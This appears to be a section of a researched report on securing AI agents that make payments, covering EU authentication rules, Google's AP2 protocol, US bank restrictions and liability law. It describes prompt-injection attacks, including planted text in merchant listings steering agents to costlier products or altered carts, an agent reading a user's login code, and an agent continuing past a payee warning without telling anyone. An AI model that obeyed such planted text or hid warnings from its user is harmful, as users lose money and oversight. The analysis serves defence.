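Google and Microsoft have released research code for CaMeL and FIDES, respectively, and other researchers have built on it. The published designs of consumer products include parts of the idea. Chrome keeps unfiltered web content away from the critic that reviews each action, whereas CaMeL keeps it away from the planner. bunq's sub-agent only partly shields Finn's main model. OpenAI and Anthropic describe browser agents that are trained to resist malicious instructions, have their actions checked and ask for approval,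 but neither company describes a planner that finishes its work before the agent reads a page.

One reason is that a general browser agent visits millions of sites, and nobody has written policies for them. A bank or tax office that builds its own assistant is better placed to write policies because it controls the tools, knows the format of every result, and already keeps a record of whom the customer pays or where a benefit goes.

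## Human confirmation and signed payments: European payment rules and the AP2 protocol

Several of the defences described so far leave the hardest decisions to the user. A bank using CaMeL might ask the customer about an unfamiliar account number, and Chrome's agent asks before it opens a bank's site. Confirmation protects the user only if the request describes the payment correctly and nobody can change the payment afterwards. European law has rules on both points for bank payments, and Google's AP2 protocol applies similar ideas to purchases by AI agents.

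### Two factors and a code for one payment

European banks must normally use strong customer authentication when a customer makes an electronic payment. The customer proves their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), or something they are (such as a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the technical rules and requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, so that a thief who obtains one does not also get the other.

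Two factors show that the customer is present, but not what the customer is agreeing to. Article 5 of the regulation, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, therefore requires dynamic linking, which makes an approval code valid for only one amount and one payee. The bank must:

- show the customer the amount and the payee
- generate a code that is specific to both
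- accept the code only for the amount and payee the customer agreed to
- treat the code as void if either of them changes

The bank must also protect the information it displays to the customer from tampering. If the customer approves several payments together, Article 5 ties the code to the total and the named payees, but not to the amount each payee receives. When an agent pays a month's bills in one batch, the customer therefore has more to check, and the code gives weaker protection against changes to individual amounts.

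Since 9 October 2025, most banks in the euro area have also had to check the payee's name before a euro transfer. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which replies that they match, nearly match or do not match. The payer sees the result before approving the payment and may go ahead despite a warning. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank think the check may help contain fraud, but the figures in their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) end in 2024, before the check became compulsory.

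### A €480 payment, changed before and after approval

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a €480 invoice from a carpenter trading as Byrne Joinery. The agent fills in the bank's form, and the bank asks the user to approve the payment on a phone. An attacker could interfere at different points:

| What the attacker changes | Dynamic linking | Payee-name check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The account number, before approval | Does not help, because the code is valid for the false account | Warns that the name and account do not match |
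| The name and the account number, before approval | Does not help | Gives no warning if the false account is in the false name |
| The account number, after approval | Voids the code, so the bank rejects the payment | Has already run on the genuine account |
| The amount, after approval | Voids the code | Does not look at amounts |

Dynamic linking does little against text planted in an invoice, because the text affects the payment before the user approves it. By the time the user sees the order, it already contains the attacker's account number. The bank can show that number accurately, generate a code for it and comply fully with Article 5. Dynamic linking protects against other attacks, such as malicious software that swaps the account number after the user has approved the right payment.

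The name check is therefore the main protection against an altered invoice, but it works only if someone reads the warning. When an agent fills in the form, the warning may appear on the page the agent is using, and the agent could continue without telling anyone. The bank can avoid this by repeating the warning on the phone screen where the user approves the payment.

Dynamic linking makes an extra payment easier to notice. If planted text leads the agent to start a second transfer, that transfer normally needs its own authentication code, and the user receives an unexpected approval request. If the testers at the unnamed business bank had tried a payment with the code that ran in the customer's session, it would probably have triggered such a request. An altered €480 payment is harder to notice because the user is expecting a request for €480.

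### Payments that need no approval

Banks can skip strong authentication in some cases, including when a customer:

- looks at a balance or recent transactions
- pays someone on their list of trusted payees
- repeats a payment of the same amount to the same payee
- moves money between their own accounts at the same bank
- makes a remote payment of up to €30
- makes a remote payment of up to €500 that the bank's analysis rates as low risk

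The last exemption could cover the carpenter's invoice, in which case the user might never see an approval request. To use it for a transfer of €480, a bank must have kept fraud on such transfers at or below 0.005% of their value. The EBA and ECB put the average fraud rate for all credit transfers in 2024 at about 0.001%, so many banks could probably qualify.

Banks that use this exemption have to check each payment for signs of fraud. The European Commission requires every bank to consider factors including the amount, known fraud scenarios and signs of malware when it monitors payments. An agent misled by an invoice leaves no malware to find, but a large payment to a new payee would still look unusual. That is a good reason for banks not to apply the exemption to payments to anyone the customer has never paid before.

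The exemption for small payments has a second limit. The bank must ask for approval again once the payments since the last approval exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank applies. Without this, a thief could take any amount through repeated €30 payments. Adding someone to the list of trusted payees also requires strong authentication.

### When the agent can read the code

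A one-time code is supposed to show that the customer has their phone. Many people also receive text messages on their computer, and some services send codes by email. In Brave's demonstration, Comet's agent opened the user's mailbox and read a login code. An agent with the same access could start a payment, read the bank's message and type in the code.

The code would still be specific to the amount and payee, so the bank would accept it. The message might show "€480 to account ending 4417", but its only reader would be the agent that had already accepted the false account number. Dynamic linking relies on the customer comparing the payment on the screen with the one they intended, and nobody would have done so. The two factors would also no longer be independent in practice, since whoever controlled the browser would have both.

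The regulation's recitals, which EU Monitor reproduces, allow banks to use digital signatures instead of codes that someone can copy. A banking app can hold a signing key on the phone and use it only after the customer has seen the payment and given a fingerprint, so there is no code for the agent to read. This works better if the agent runs on another device, because an agent that can operate the phone could reach the approval screen itself and wait for the customer's fingerprint.

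### What European fraud figures show about approval

Reported payment fraud in the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion. According to the EBA and ECB, fraudsters manipulated the customer into making the payment in 74% of credit transfer fraud by value, up from 65% a year earlier. They altered a customer's genuine order in only about 1%. Dynamic linking may be one reason why that share is so low, and why fraudsters now focus on deceiving customers.

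Transfers that went through strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those that did not, probably because banks ask for it when a payment is large or risky, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to judge whether it prevents fraud. Card payments provide better evidence. Relative to spending, card fraud was about 17 times as common in payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area as in domestic payments. The law may not require strong authentication when the recipient is outside the area. The EBA (2025) said in its announcement of the report that fraudsters often target payments exempt from strong authentication or trick customers into authenticating fraudulent ones. Customers bore about 85% of the fraud losses on transfers.

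More recent national figures suggest that fraud has kept growing. In Ireland, fraudulent payments rose by more than a quarter to €180 million in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

These statistics have no category for AI agents. If an agent entered a false account number and the customer approved it, the bank would probably record the case as manipulation of the payer. If the agent also supplied the code, the bank might record a fraudulent order or no fraud at all. An increase in attacks on agents could therefore be hard to see in the official figures.

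### How AP2 signs a purchase

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 so that a shop and a payment company could verify that a user had authorised an agent's purchase. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe its five roles:

| Role | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart and prepares the payment |
| Merchant | Signs the final checkout and verifies that the user authorised it |
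| Credential provider | Verifies the user's authorisation and issues a payment token for the purchase |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the token fits the checkout and settles the payment |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are authorising, obtains consent and starts the signing |

Language models may fill several of these roles, but the trusted surface must be ordinary software. AP2 records the user's authorisation in mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate is for the merchant, and a payment mandate is for the companies that handle the money. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

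1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed checkout, which is a short string computed from its contents.
3. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the user, who approves them, and the signing takes place.
4. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a token.
5. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate, the processor settles the payment, and both sides issue receipts.

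Any change to the checkout would produce a different hash, so if someone raised the price after the user approved it, the hash in the mandates would no longer match and the payment would fail. AP2 therefore protects a purchase after approval much as dynamic linking protects a bank transfer, but it covers the whole cart as well as the amount and payee.

In April 2026, Google added support to AP2 for purchases made after the user has left. The user first signs open mandates, which name the agent's signing key and set limits such as a maximum price and a list of permitted sellers. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs closed mandates for that specific purchase, and the merchant and credential provider check that the purchase stays within the user's limits.

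This is convenient for someone who wants a concert ticket the moment it goes on sale, but the user has approved a range of possible purchases and will not see the one the agent chooses. Article 5 has no obvious equivalent, because a European approval code must be tied to a specific payee and amount. A European bank might have to contact the user again at the time of purchase or rely on an exemption.

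### What a merchant's text can change before the signature

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) points out that Google's security document for AP2 calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The document relies on limits in the mandates to contain the damage. Three studies published in 2026 examined what an attacker could still do before anyone signed.

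In January 2026, *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta) tested an AP2 shopping agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each trial began with the same request for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, the agent never prioritized an irrelevant product. In ten more, a merchant's product description contained planted instructions, and the agent ranked that merchant's product first every time. Six of those rankings clearly contradicted the user's request.

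In the last ten trials, the user tried to get other customers' data from the agent and succeeded twice. Because the attacker was the user, these trials do not measure the risk from a stranger's text. The ranking result is more relevant, but it comes from one request and one model. A user who saw the list could also still have chosen a different pair of shoes.

Louck and colleagues' study, published in September, followed the attack further, in some cases as far as the signed cart. They used Google's own sample software with the small Gemini Flash-Lite models associated with it, and placed the attacker's text in merchants' product descriptions:

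| What the text changed | Trials | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | 50 | 90% |
| The contents or price of the signed cart | 50 | 56% |
| Which of two suitable products the agent chose | 90 | 73.3% |

These rates are for a determined attacker, because the team had rewritten the attack texts after earlier versions worked less well. The first versions succeeded in 32% of trials for the attack on payment methods and 14% for the attack on the cart.

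The attack on the agent's choice made a false claim about the products, for example that the cheaper one was no longer available, but contained no instruction. The agent then chose the more expensive product. Every signature was valid because the cart listed a real product at its advertised price. The false account number on an invoice works the same way.

Stronger models did not reliably resist the false claims. Across 17 Google models, the claims succeeded in 23% to 73% of trials, and the larger Pro models were near the top of that range. GPT-5.5 accepted them in 41% of trials. Claude Opus 5 accepted them in only 1.2%, often because it checked availability with the merchant or suggested another product. A model can therefore learn to verify a seller's claims, but the designers of a payment protocol cannot choose which model each shopper uses.

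Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. It rejected a false claim in all eight trials when the user pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read the same kind of claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording, but it never did so when the page lacked the claim. The samples are small and the assistant was only making recommendations, but planted text normally reaches an assistant through a page.

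### Limits that the user approves in advance

*Beyond the Mandate*, published in August, lists 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high risk in at least one type of system. No complete public AP2 system existed, so Aviv and colleagues built their own and demonstrated five attacks that together covered the eight high-risk threats. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible in a system with the necessary weaknesses, but not how common those weaknesses will be.

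In one of the five, a user wants a camera for no more than $50 and will not be present for the purchase. A merchant's terms and price data suggest that the agent needs permission to spend up to $80 and that the seller's identity will be settled later. An update has weakened the component that should flag this. The user sees an expected price of $50 and an explanation that the higher limit is needed as headroom, and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and all the signatures are valid.

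Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and flag any mandate that does not limit who may receive the money. Ordinary software should reject a maximum above the user's stated limit, whatever reason the merchant gives. In the camera example, this check would stop the purchase even if the user noticed nothing.

Another demonstration concerns the information that companies use to decide whether to require an extra identity check. In AP2's sample software, the shopping agent supplies this information and nobody checks its source. A thief with a stolen card could run an agent that reports a low risk and claims the check has already taken place. The remedy is to accept this information only when an authorised source has signed it. European banks should be similarly careful about letting an agent's assurances influence whether they skip an approval.

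### Tying the cart to the listing

Louck and colleagues propose a defence, A-VIP, that does not depend on recognising suspicious text. It has three main parts.

The agent receives a single-use token tied to the login session and no longer tells the credential provider whose payment methods to look up, so planted text cannot substitute another customer's name.

A-VIP also records each product and price when the merchant displays them, then compares the signed cart with that record. It rejects an item that was not on display, a changed price, a larger quantity than the user asked for, a total that does not add up, or a payee other than the shop that displayed the product. These checks compare values and add up totals, so rewording the planted text does not affect them. They stopped the tested attacks on payment lookups and carts without rejecting any legitimate purchases.

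But they stopped none of the 68 successful attacks on the agent's choice that the team checked, because those carts matched the listing. The third part of A-VIP asks the user whenever the agent has picked a more expensive product than the cheapest one that meets the request, and it flagged all 68. In 24 harmless cases where the more expensive product was the right choice, it still asked about all 16 where the user had set no budget, but about none of the eight where the user had set one.

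Setting a budget is an easy way to avoid those questions, but a dishonest merchant could presumably still get the agent to spend more than necessary. If a user allows €500 and a suitable product costs €300, the merchant could try to steer the agent to one that costs €450. A budget also doesn't detect a worse product at the same price, an unwanted accessory sold as part of a single item, or an unfair listed price.

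AP2's existing limits would help if developers used them. Louck and colleagues applied a list of permitted payees and a maximum price to carts that their attacks had corrupted. The list rejected all 634 carts that sent money to the wrong seller, and the maximum rejected all 534 with an inflated price. The maximum allowed all 597 carts with an added item because the total had not changed. Google's sample agent for users who are present leaves these limits empty. Google accepted the report about payment lookups as a moderately severe bug and was working on a fix when the paper appeared.

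A-VIP works better for shop purchases than for the carpenter's invoice. A shop displays a product before the agent puts it in the cart, so the two records can be compared. An emailed invoice is often the only record of the account number, so a check that the payment matches the invoice would approve a payment to the thief's account. The bank needs a record the attacker did not write, such as the customer's saved payees.

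### What a useful approval request shows

If an agent asks "Shall I pay the carpenter now?", the user will say yes, because they want the carpenter paid. But the question doesn't mention the account, which is the detail that is wrong. A more useful request might read: "Pay €480 to Byrne Joinery, account ending 4417? You have not paid this account before. The number came from an email attachment, and the bank holding the account says the name does not match."

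Each part of the request gives the user something to compare with what they know. Few people remember a carpenter's account number, so showing it is not enough. They are more likely to know whether they have paid the carpenter before, and they can check the account number by phoning the carpenter, using contact details from somewhere other than the invoice. For a purchase, the request should also show the cheaper product that the agent did not choose. For an open mandate, it should show the most the agent could spend, when the permission ends and who could receive the money.

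Ordinary software should write the approval request from the payment order, because the agent's summary may repeat what an attacker told it. Approval screens can also be made misleading, so the bank or trusted surface has to control the whole screen. The agent's chat window is a poor place for an approval. The bank's app on a separate phone is better, provided the agent cannot operate the phone or read its messages.

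The same principles apply to government services. Before an agent submits a benefit claim, the citizen could see which answers have changed since the last claim and which document each new answer came from. A change to the bank account that receives the benefit should have its own confirmation request, because the citizen could miss it among dozens of lines on a summary page.

### People get used to saying yes

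The research on AP2 includes no study of how often people wrongly approve an agent's payments. Louck and colleagues note only that their defence depends on the user reviewing the request rather than approving it automatically. Older research on browsers and phones suggests that many users will not review it.

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings shown to real users. Chrome users continued past 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate. But they continued past at most a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, and Firefox users continued past about a tenth. Many certificate warnings were false alarms, so some users were right to continue. The study suggests that people do respond to warnings when the design is good and the danger is usually real.

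Permission requests did worse than phishing warnings. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an Android app. In their online survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. An agent's approval request is more like a permission request than a phishing warning, because it appears during a task the user has chosen and is nearly always harmless.

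The European fraud figures are the best evidence on payments themselves. Banks reported about 1.17 million fraudulent transfers in 2024, and in 71% of them the fraudster had manipulated the customer into paying. Many of those customers would have seen the correct amount and payee before they approved. The comparison with agents is imperfect because a scammer often spends time winning the victim's trust, while a user whose agent has read a false invoice has not been persuaded in this way. That user has less reason to check the payment, but may find it easier to stop if something looks wrong.

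### When to ask

Users read approval requests less carefully as the requests become more frequent, so a bank has to choose which actions should require approval. If it asked users to approve every action that CaMeL's policies block, they would soon stop reading the requests carefully.

Suppose an agent makes 40 payments a month, 36 of them in usual amounts to saved payees and four to accounts the user has never paid. Asking the user to confirm only payments to new payees, rather than every payment, cuts the number of requests from 480 a year to 48 and still covers the payments most likely to contain a false account number.

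The amount matters too, but it is a poor rule by itself. If the bank asks the user to confirm only payments over €200, an attacker can demand €190 repeatedly. A limit on the total paid since the last approval, like the one for small payments in European law, catches the repeated payments. For the carpenter's €480 bill, the account being new is a better reason to ask than the amount.

Some actions that don't involve a payment also need approval. These include changing a phone number or address, adding or changing a saved payee, sending documents to someone outside the bank and submitting a legal declaration. Checking a balance does not need separate approval, unless the agent can also send that information elsewhere.

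Software should refuse some payments without asking the user to confirm them. If the user said "no more than $50" and the agent proposes $80, software can reject the payment. It can also reject payments to anyone who isn't on a list the user has set. If the user is asleep, the agent could hold any payment outside those limits until morning. That delay matters little for a carpenter's invoice, but may mean missing out on a concert ticket.

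## Who may enter and who bears the loss: US banks restrict agents in 2026

In October 2026 several of the largest US banks said they would block outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or moving money. They mainly cited safety, and some added that nobody had settled who pays when an agent sends money to the wrong place. Existing law partly answers that question, but the answer varies by country.

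### What the banks reported

The banks' concern had been growing for some weeks. In September, six major banks warned of new fraud, privacy and payment risks from shopping agents (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). The same month, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can read bank data through Plaid.

On 13 October JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that letting in just any outside agent was too risky for the bank and its clients. JPMorgan refuses access when it detects an agent using a customer's login details, a spokesperson told Hong (2026) in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. The next day Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorised. Citi said it did not let outside agents log in or make transactions, according to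 Albu (2026) in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

Mills's article about agents already inside customers' accounts came out on 22 October. Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, and the article's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. The first restrictions had come more than a week earlier, so the article did not cause them.

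EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Mills relied largely on unnamed people and that Reuters could not immediately verify the account. The article did not say that each of the four banks had confirmed an incident, and Morgan Stanley denied seeing rogue agents. Mills told CBS News, for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), that in many cases customers had simply shared their passwords. None of these reports blames planted text for the agents that seemed to exceed their instructions.

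Some other evidence suggests that agents are common in bank accounts. Darwinium, which has a commercial interest in the problem, surveyed 500 fraud, risk and security leaders, and 55% had seen legitimate agent activity connected with customers' accounts (Digital Transactions, 2026). It is hard to know how they judged legitimacy. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish an agent the customer had authorised from one that had got in on its own.

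Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, described the same difficulty at a conference covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Ward had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that Truist's systems would distinguish their activity from his own. If other banks are in the same position, many agents will get past a ban. The ban could still matter in a dispute, because the bank can argue that the customer broke its rules by sharing a password.

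### A token instead of a password

The banks left one route open. Outside agents can see accounts but cannot move money on their own, as PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) summarises the policy. Citi and JPMorgan both support sharing data through open-banking providers, as companies like Plaid are known. The connection typically works like this:

1. The customer asks an app to connect an account, and the app sends them to the bank's own login page.
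2. The customer logs in there and chooses what to share, so the app never sees the password.
3. The bank issues a token that permits certain requests, such as reading balances and transactions.
4. The provider sends the token with each request, and the bank's software refuses anything the token does not cover.

The customer can cancel the token without changing the password, and the bank can see which company is making the request. A planted instruction cannot expand the token's permissions, because ordinary software at the bank enforces them. If a transfer description leads a read-only agent to attempt a payment, the payment fails, although the agent may still mislead its user.

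These connections were designed for people using apps. In May the Financial Data Exchange, an industry body that sets standards for sharing bank data, found that the access rules assume a human is giving permission and started writing new ones, according to the newsletter AI for FIs (2026). Meta and Sierra, an AI customer-service company, are developing a protocol called Poppy, which would let a personal agent identify itself to a company and obtain the customer's permission. Some of the banks that block agents are helping to design Meta's official route, according to *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026).

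Identifying an agent does not show whether someone has misled it. Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, told the same conference as Ward that a bank needs to confirm that it has the right human, that the right agent is acting for them, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant it to do what it did. An agent that pays the false account on an altered invoice passes every check except the last. A bank can try to make that last check by asking the customer, but this has the difficulties described in the previous section.

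### Accounts that limit the loss

Another approach is to let the agent spend only a small amount of money. In May 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood launched trading accounts for agents. The money sits in a separate account, and the customer can set firm spending limits and shut the agent off with one tap.

Suppose a customer has $12,000 and moves $300 into such an account. Planted text could lead the agent to waste all $300, but the agent could not spend the other $11,700 unless it had other access to that money or the account refilled automatically. This limit holds even if the model follows the planted text and the bank fails to recognise it. The stop button is less dependable because the customer has to notice the problem before using it.

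The design limits the size of the loss, but the customer still bears it. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent," American Banker reports. Those terms may be acceptable to someone who has put in $300, but they would be bad for someone whose agent has access to a whole current account.

Scalable Capital, a German bank, instead limits what an AI assistant can do. Since August its customers have been able to use ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to analyse investments and prepare trades. The customer approves each trade, and the assistant cannot make payments or withdraw money. An attacker could still influence which investment the assistant suggests, but could not make it send the customer's savings to another account.

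### What counts as unauthorised under Regulation E

In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, determines who bears the loss from most electronic transfers out of a consumer's bank account. Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

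When a thief uses a lost or stolen card or code, the customer loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the loss. After that, they can lose up to $500. If they don't report fraud within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, they can lose everything taken after those 60 days.

The definition has an exception that is important for agents. A transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who initiated it the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. In the official interpretation's example, the consumer is fully liable when a relative or co-worker given access takes more than the consumer allowed.

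Banks can apply this directly to an agent with a shared password. *AI in banking*, published by Backbase, which sells software to banks, quotes the example of someone who hands another person a payment card to buy a sandwich, and that person buys a Tesla. JPMorgan's executives likewise said in October that customers could be liable if an agent with their login details did something the customers did not want. Beliūnas reads the regulation the same way.

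The analogy is weaker when a third party's text caused the payment. Suppose the agent in the previous section's example pays €480, or its equivalent in dollars, to a thief's account instead of the carpenter's, and the customer never sees an approval request. There are at least three ways to apply the definition:

| Who initiated the transfer? | What follows | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent, or the company that runs it | The customer supplied the password, so the exception applies and the customer bears the loss | The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither |
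| The customer, using the agent as a tool | Nobody else initiated the transfer, so it was not unauthorised | The customer never chose this payee and may not have known about the payment |
| The thief, by means of the planted text | The thief had no authority and did not get the password from the customer, so the bank must refund | The thief never had access to the account, and the order came from the customer's own agent |

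The last reading fits the purpose of the law best, because the person who took the money is a stranger to the customer. The official interpretation also gives it some support, since it treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access by fraud. That would help a victim of something like the Comet attack, in which the thief obtains a login code. In the case of the altered invoice, the thief obtains a payment but no means of access, so a court would have to extend the principle to cover it.

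Treating an agent as a tool creates a problem for people who want banks to admit agents. They often compare agents to browsers, which customers choose for themselves. But if an agent is only a browser, a bank can say that the customer made any payment the agent made. The customer could reply that malicious software in a browser can also send a payment, and nobody would say the customer initiated that one. A court could accept this comparison and still ask why the customer gave the agent the power to pay.

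If the customer did approve the false account on a phone, the claim is much weaker because the customer initiated the payment. Regulation E gives people no general right to a refund when a fraudster tricks them into paying. A confirmation screen can therefore prevent some losses, but it can also shift the rest to the customer.

### Proof and small print

The Act makes the bank prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. This could help customers, since a login from the right device shows only that someone or something used the customer's details. A bank relying on the exception for shared access may need evidence that the customer gave the password away, and it would often get that evidence from what the customer says happened.

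A bank also cannot use a contract to remove rights that the Act gives consumers. It can forbid password sharing and close the account of someone who ignores the rule, but it cannot make the customer pay for a transfer that counts as unauthorised under Regulation E. Carelessness does not increase the customer's liability either. Under the official interpretation, this is true even for people who write their PIN on their card, although the rule is different for those who give someone the PIN and let them use it.

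Regulators began looking at banks' terms in December. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), published on 7 December, reported that they were examining how banks assign liability for agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was looking at whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who gave agents access. These inquiries do not establish that the terms are unfair. That may depend on whether a term repeats the existing exception or goes further, for example by making customers liable for every payment in a session that an agent had used.

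The law treats Robinhood's clause differently because Regulation E largely excludes transfers made to buy or sell securities through a registered broker. Regulation E also excludes business accounts. For those accounts, state commercial law generally lets a bank charge a payment to the customer if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed to. A small firm whose agent pays a false invoice could therefore be worse off than a consumer, even though firms receive more invoices.

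### The European and British rules

Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer agreed to it in the way arranged with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank has to prove that a payment was authorised, and a record that someone used the customer's login is not necessarily enough.

Customers lose this protection if they commit fraud or are grossly negligent with their login details. A bank would probably argue that giving a password to an unvetted agent is grossly negligent, and a customer might answer that millions of people do the same. But if the bank did not require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. A bank that uses the exemption for low-risk payments described in the previous section therefore takes on more of the risk that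 an agent made the payment without its user's consent.

European law, unlike the October restrictions in the United States, also lets an outside company get a licence to initiate payments from customers' accounts. The company must identify itself to the bank, which may refuse it access only for objective reasons such as suspected fraud. If a payment the company initiates turns out to be unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer and can recover the money from the company if the company was at fault. An agent's developer could get such a licence or work through a company that has one. If planted text led to a payment, someone would still have to decide whether the customer had agreed to it, but the customer would not have to wait for the bank and the licensed company to settle the question.

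If the customer approves a false account number, EU law usually treats the payment as authorised. The customer can expect a refund mainly if the bank failed in a duty, such as checking the payee's name. This is partly why European customers bear most of the fraud losses on transfers.

In November 2025 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, provisionally agreed on a new payment services regulation that will change part of this. It will require banks to refund customers who approve a payment because a fraudster impersonated their bank, provided that they report the fraud to the police and the bank. If a customer had approved a payment after seeing the false request that bunq's assistant displayed, the case would look much like this kind of fraud. A false carpenter's invoice would not, because the fraudster is not pretending to be the bank. According to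 Parliament's summary, a payment that a fraudster initiates or changes will count as unauthorised. Lawyers could dispute whether this includes a payment that malicious text caused an agent to change before the customer approved it. The new rules have a long transition period, so the 2015 directive still governed payments in December 2026.

The United Kingdom goes further for payments that customers approve. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending money to the wrong recipient or for a false purpose. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the bank may deduct up to £100. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use. The rule covers bank transfers within the UK but not cards or payments abroad.

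For the altered invoice, the three systems compare roughly as follows:

| What the customer did | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved the payment to the false account | Usually no refund | Usually no refund | Refund up to £85,000, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| Gave the agent a password, but never approved this payment | Disputed | Refund, unless the bank proves consent or gross negligence | Refund, unless the bank proves consent or gross negligence |

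The British rule was written for people who had been deceived, so it fits payments by agents imperfectly. A bank could argue that the fraudster deceived only the software. If the customer approved the payment believing it would reach the carpenter, the fraudster deceived the customer as well, and the claim looks strong. If the agent paid by itself, the customer could say the payment was unauthorised and claim under the older rules, which resemble the EU's. A customer who gave the agent general permission to pay bills is in a weaker position, because the bank might say both that the customer had authorised the payment and that nobody had deceived the customer.

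British banks can refuse a claim if the customer ignored a specific warning through gross negligence. If an agent clicks past a warning about the payee's name, it could lose its user's money and also weaken their claim, though the user could fairly say that they never saw the warning.

### Is there really no law for this?

People in the industry often describe agent payments as having no rules. Athinathan said at the Orlando conference that regulators had not agreed on who is responsible when an agent fails or enables fraud, and Ward expected new regulation to follow "a new set of accidents". AI for FIs notes that US bank regulators' joint April guidance on managing models does not cover generative and agentic AI.

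Taken literally, the claim is wrong. The payment laws above apply whether a person or a program fills in the form. US contract law has dealt with software acting for people since about 2000. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract is not invalid merely because a program formed it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The thief also commits fraud in any of these countries, although that seldom helps the victim recover the money.

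None of these laws has a clear rule on whether a payment counts as the customer's own when a stranger's text misled the customer's software. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. US officials think legislation may have to settle how a customer authorises an autonomous agent and who is liable when a transaction goes wrong, according to *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Courts can apply the old definitions in the meantime, but customers who lose money before the first rulings will have to argue their cases without knowing how courts will interpret them.

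### Safety, deposits and the customer's choice

The banks have a reasonable safety reason to restrict agents, since they cannot reliably tell what an agent's user wanted and some agents still follow instructions from strangers. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, doesn't want customers to find that an agent has moved their money and be unable to tell why or where it went. 财联社 reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions.

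But the banks also have money at stake. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, put the average interest on US checking accounts at 0.1% and the rate elsewhere at 3.3% to 5%. At those rates, $10,000 earns $10 a year in a checking account and at least $330 elsewhere. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay nothing, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year. Slok argues that losing cheap deposits would also hurt the wider financial system, because banks use them to make loans.

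Supporters of agents say customers should choose their own tools. Digital Transactions notes that people already choose the browsers and devices they bank with, and that agents may be the next step. Consumer groups made a related argument for the 2024 US data-access rule, saying that people's financial records are theirs to share. On this view, a bank that benefits when customers leave cash idle should not decide which software may help them move it.

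The October restrictions could be meant to protect against theft or to keep deposits in place, since a ban on agents that move money does both. The banks' next steps will be better evidence of their motive. JPMorgan says it is working on a safer way to support agents. If banks let identified agents make small or pre-approved payments once they can limit the losses, safety will look like the main reason. If they also restrict read-only access or make it expensive, the suspicion that they want to keep deposits will be harder to dismiss, because a read-only agent cannot move money but can tell its user where to get a better rate.

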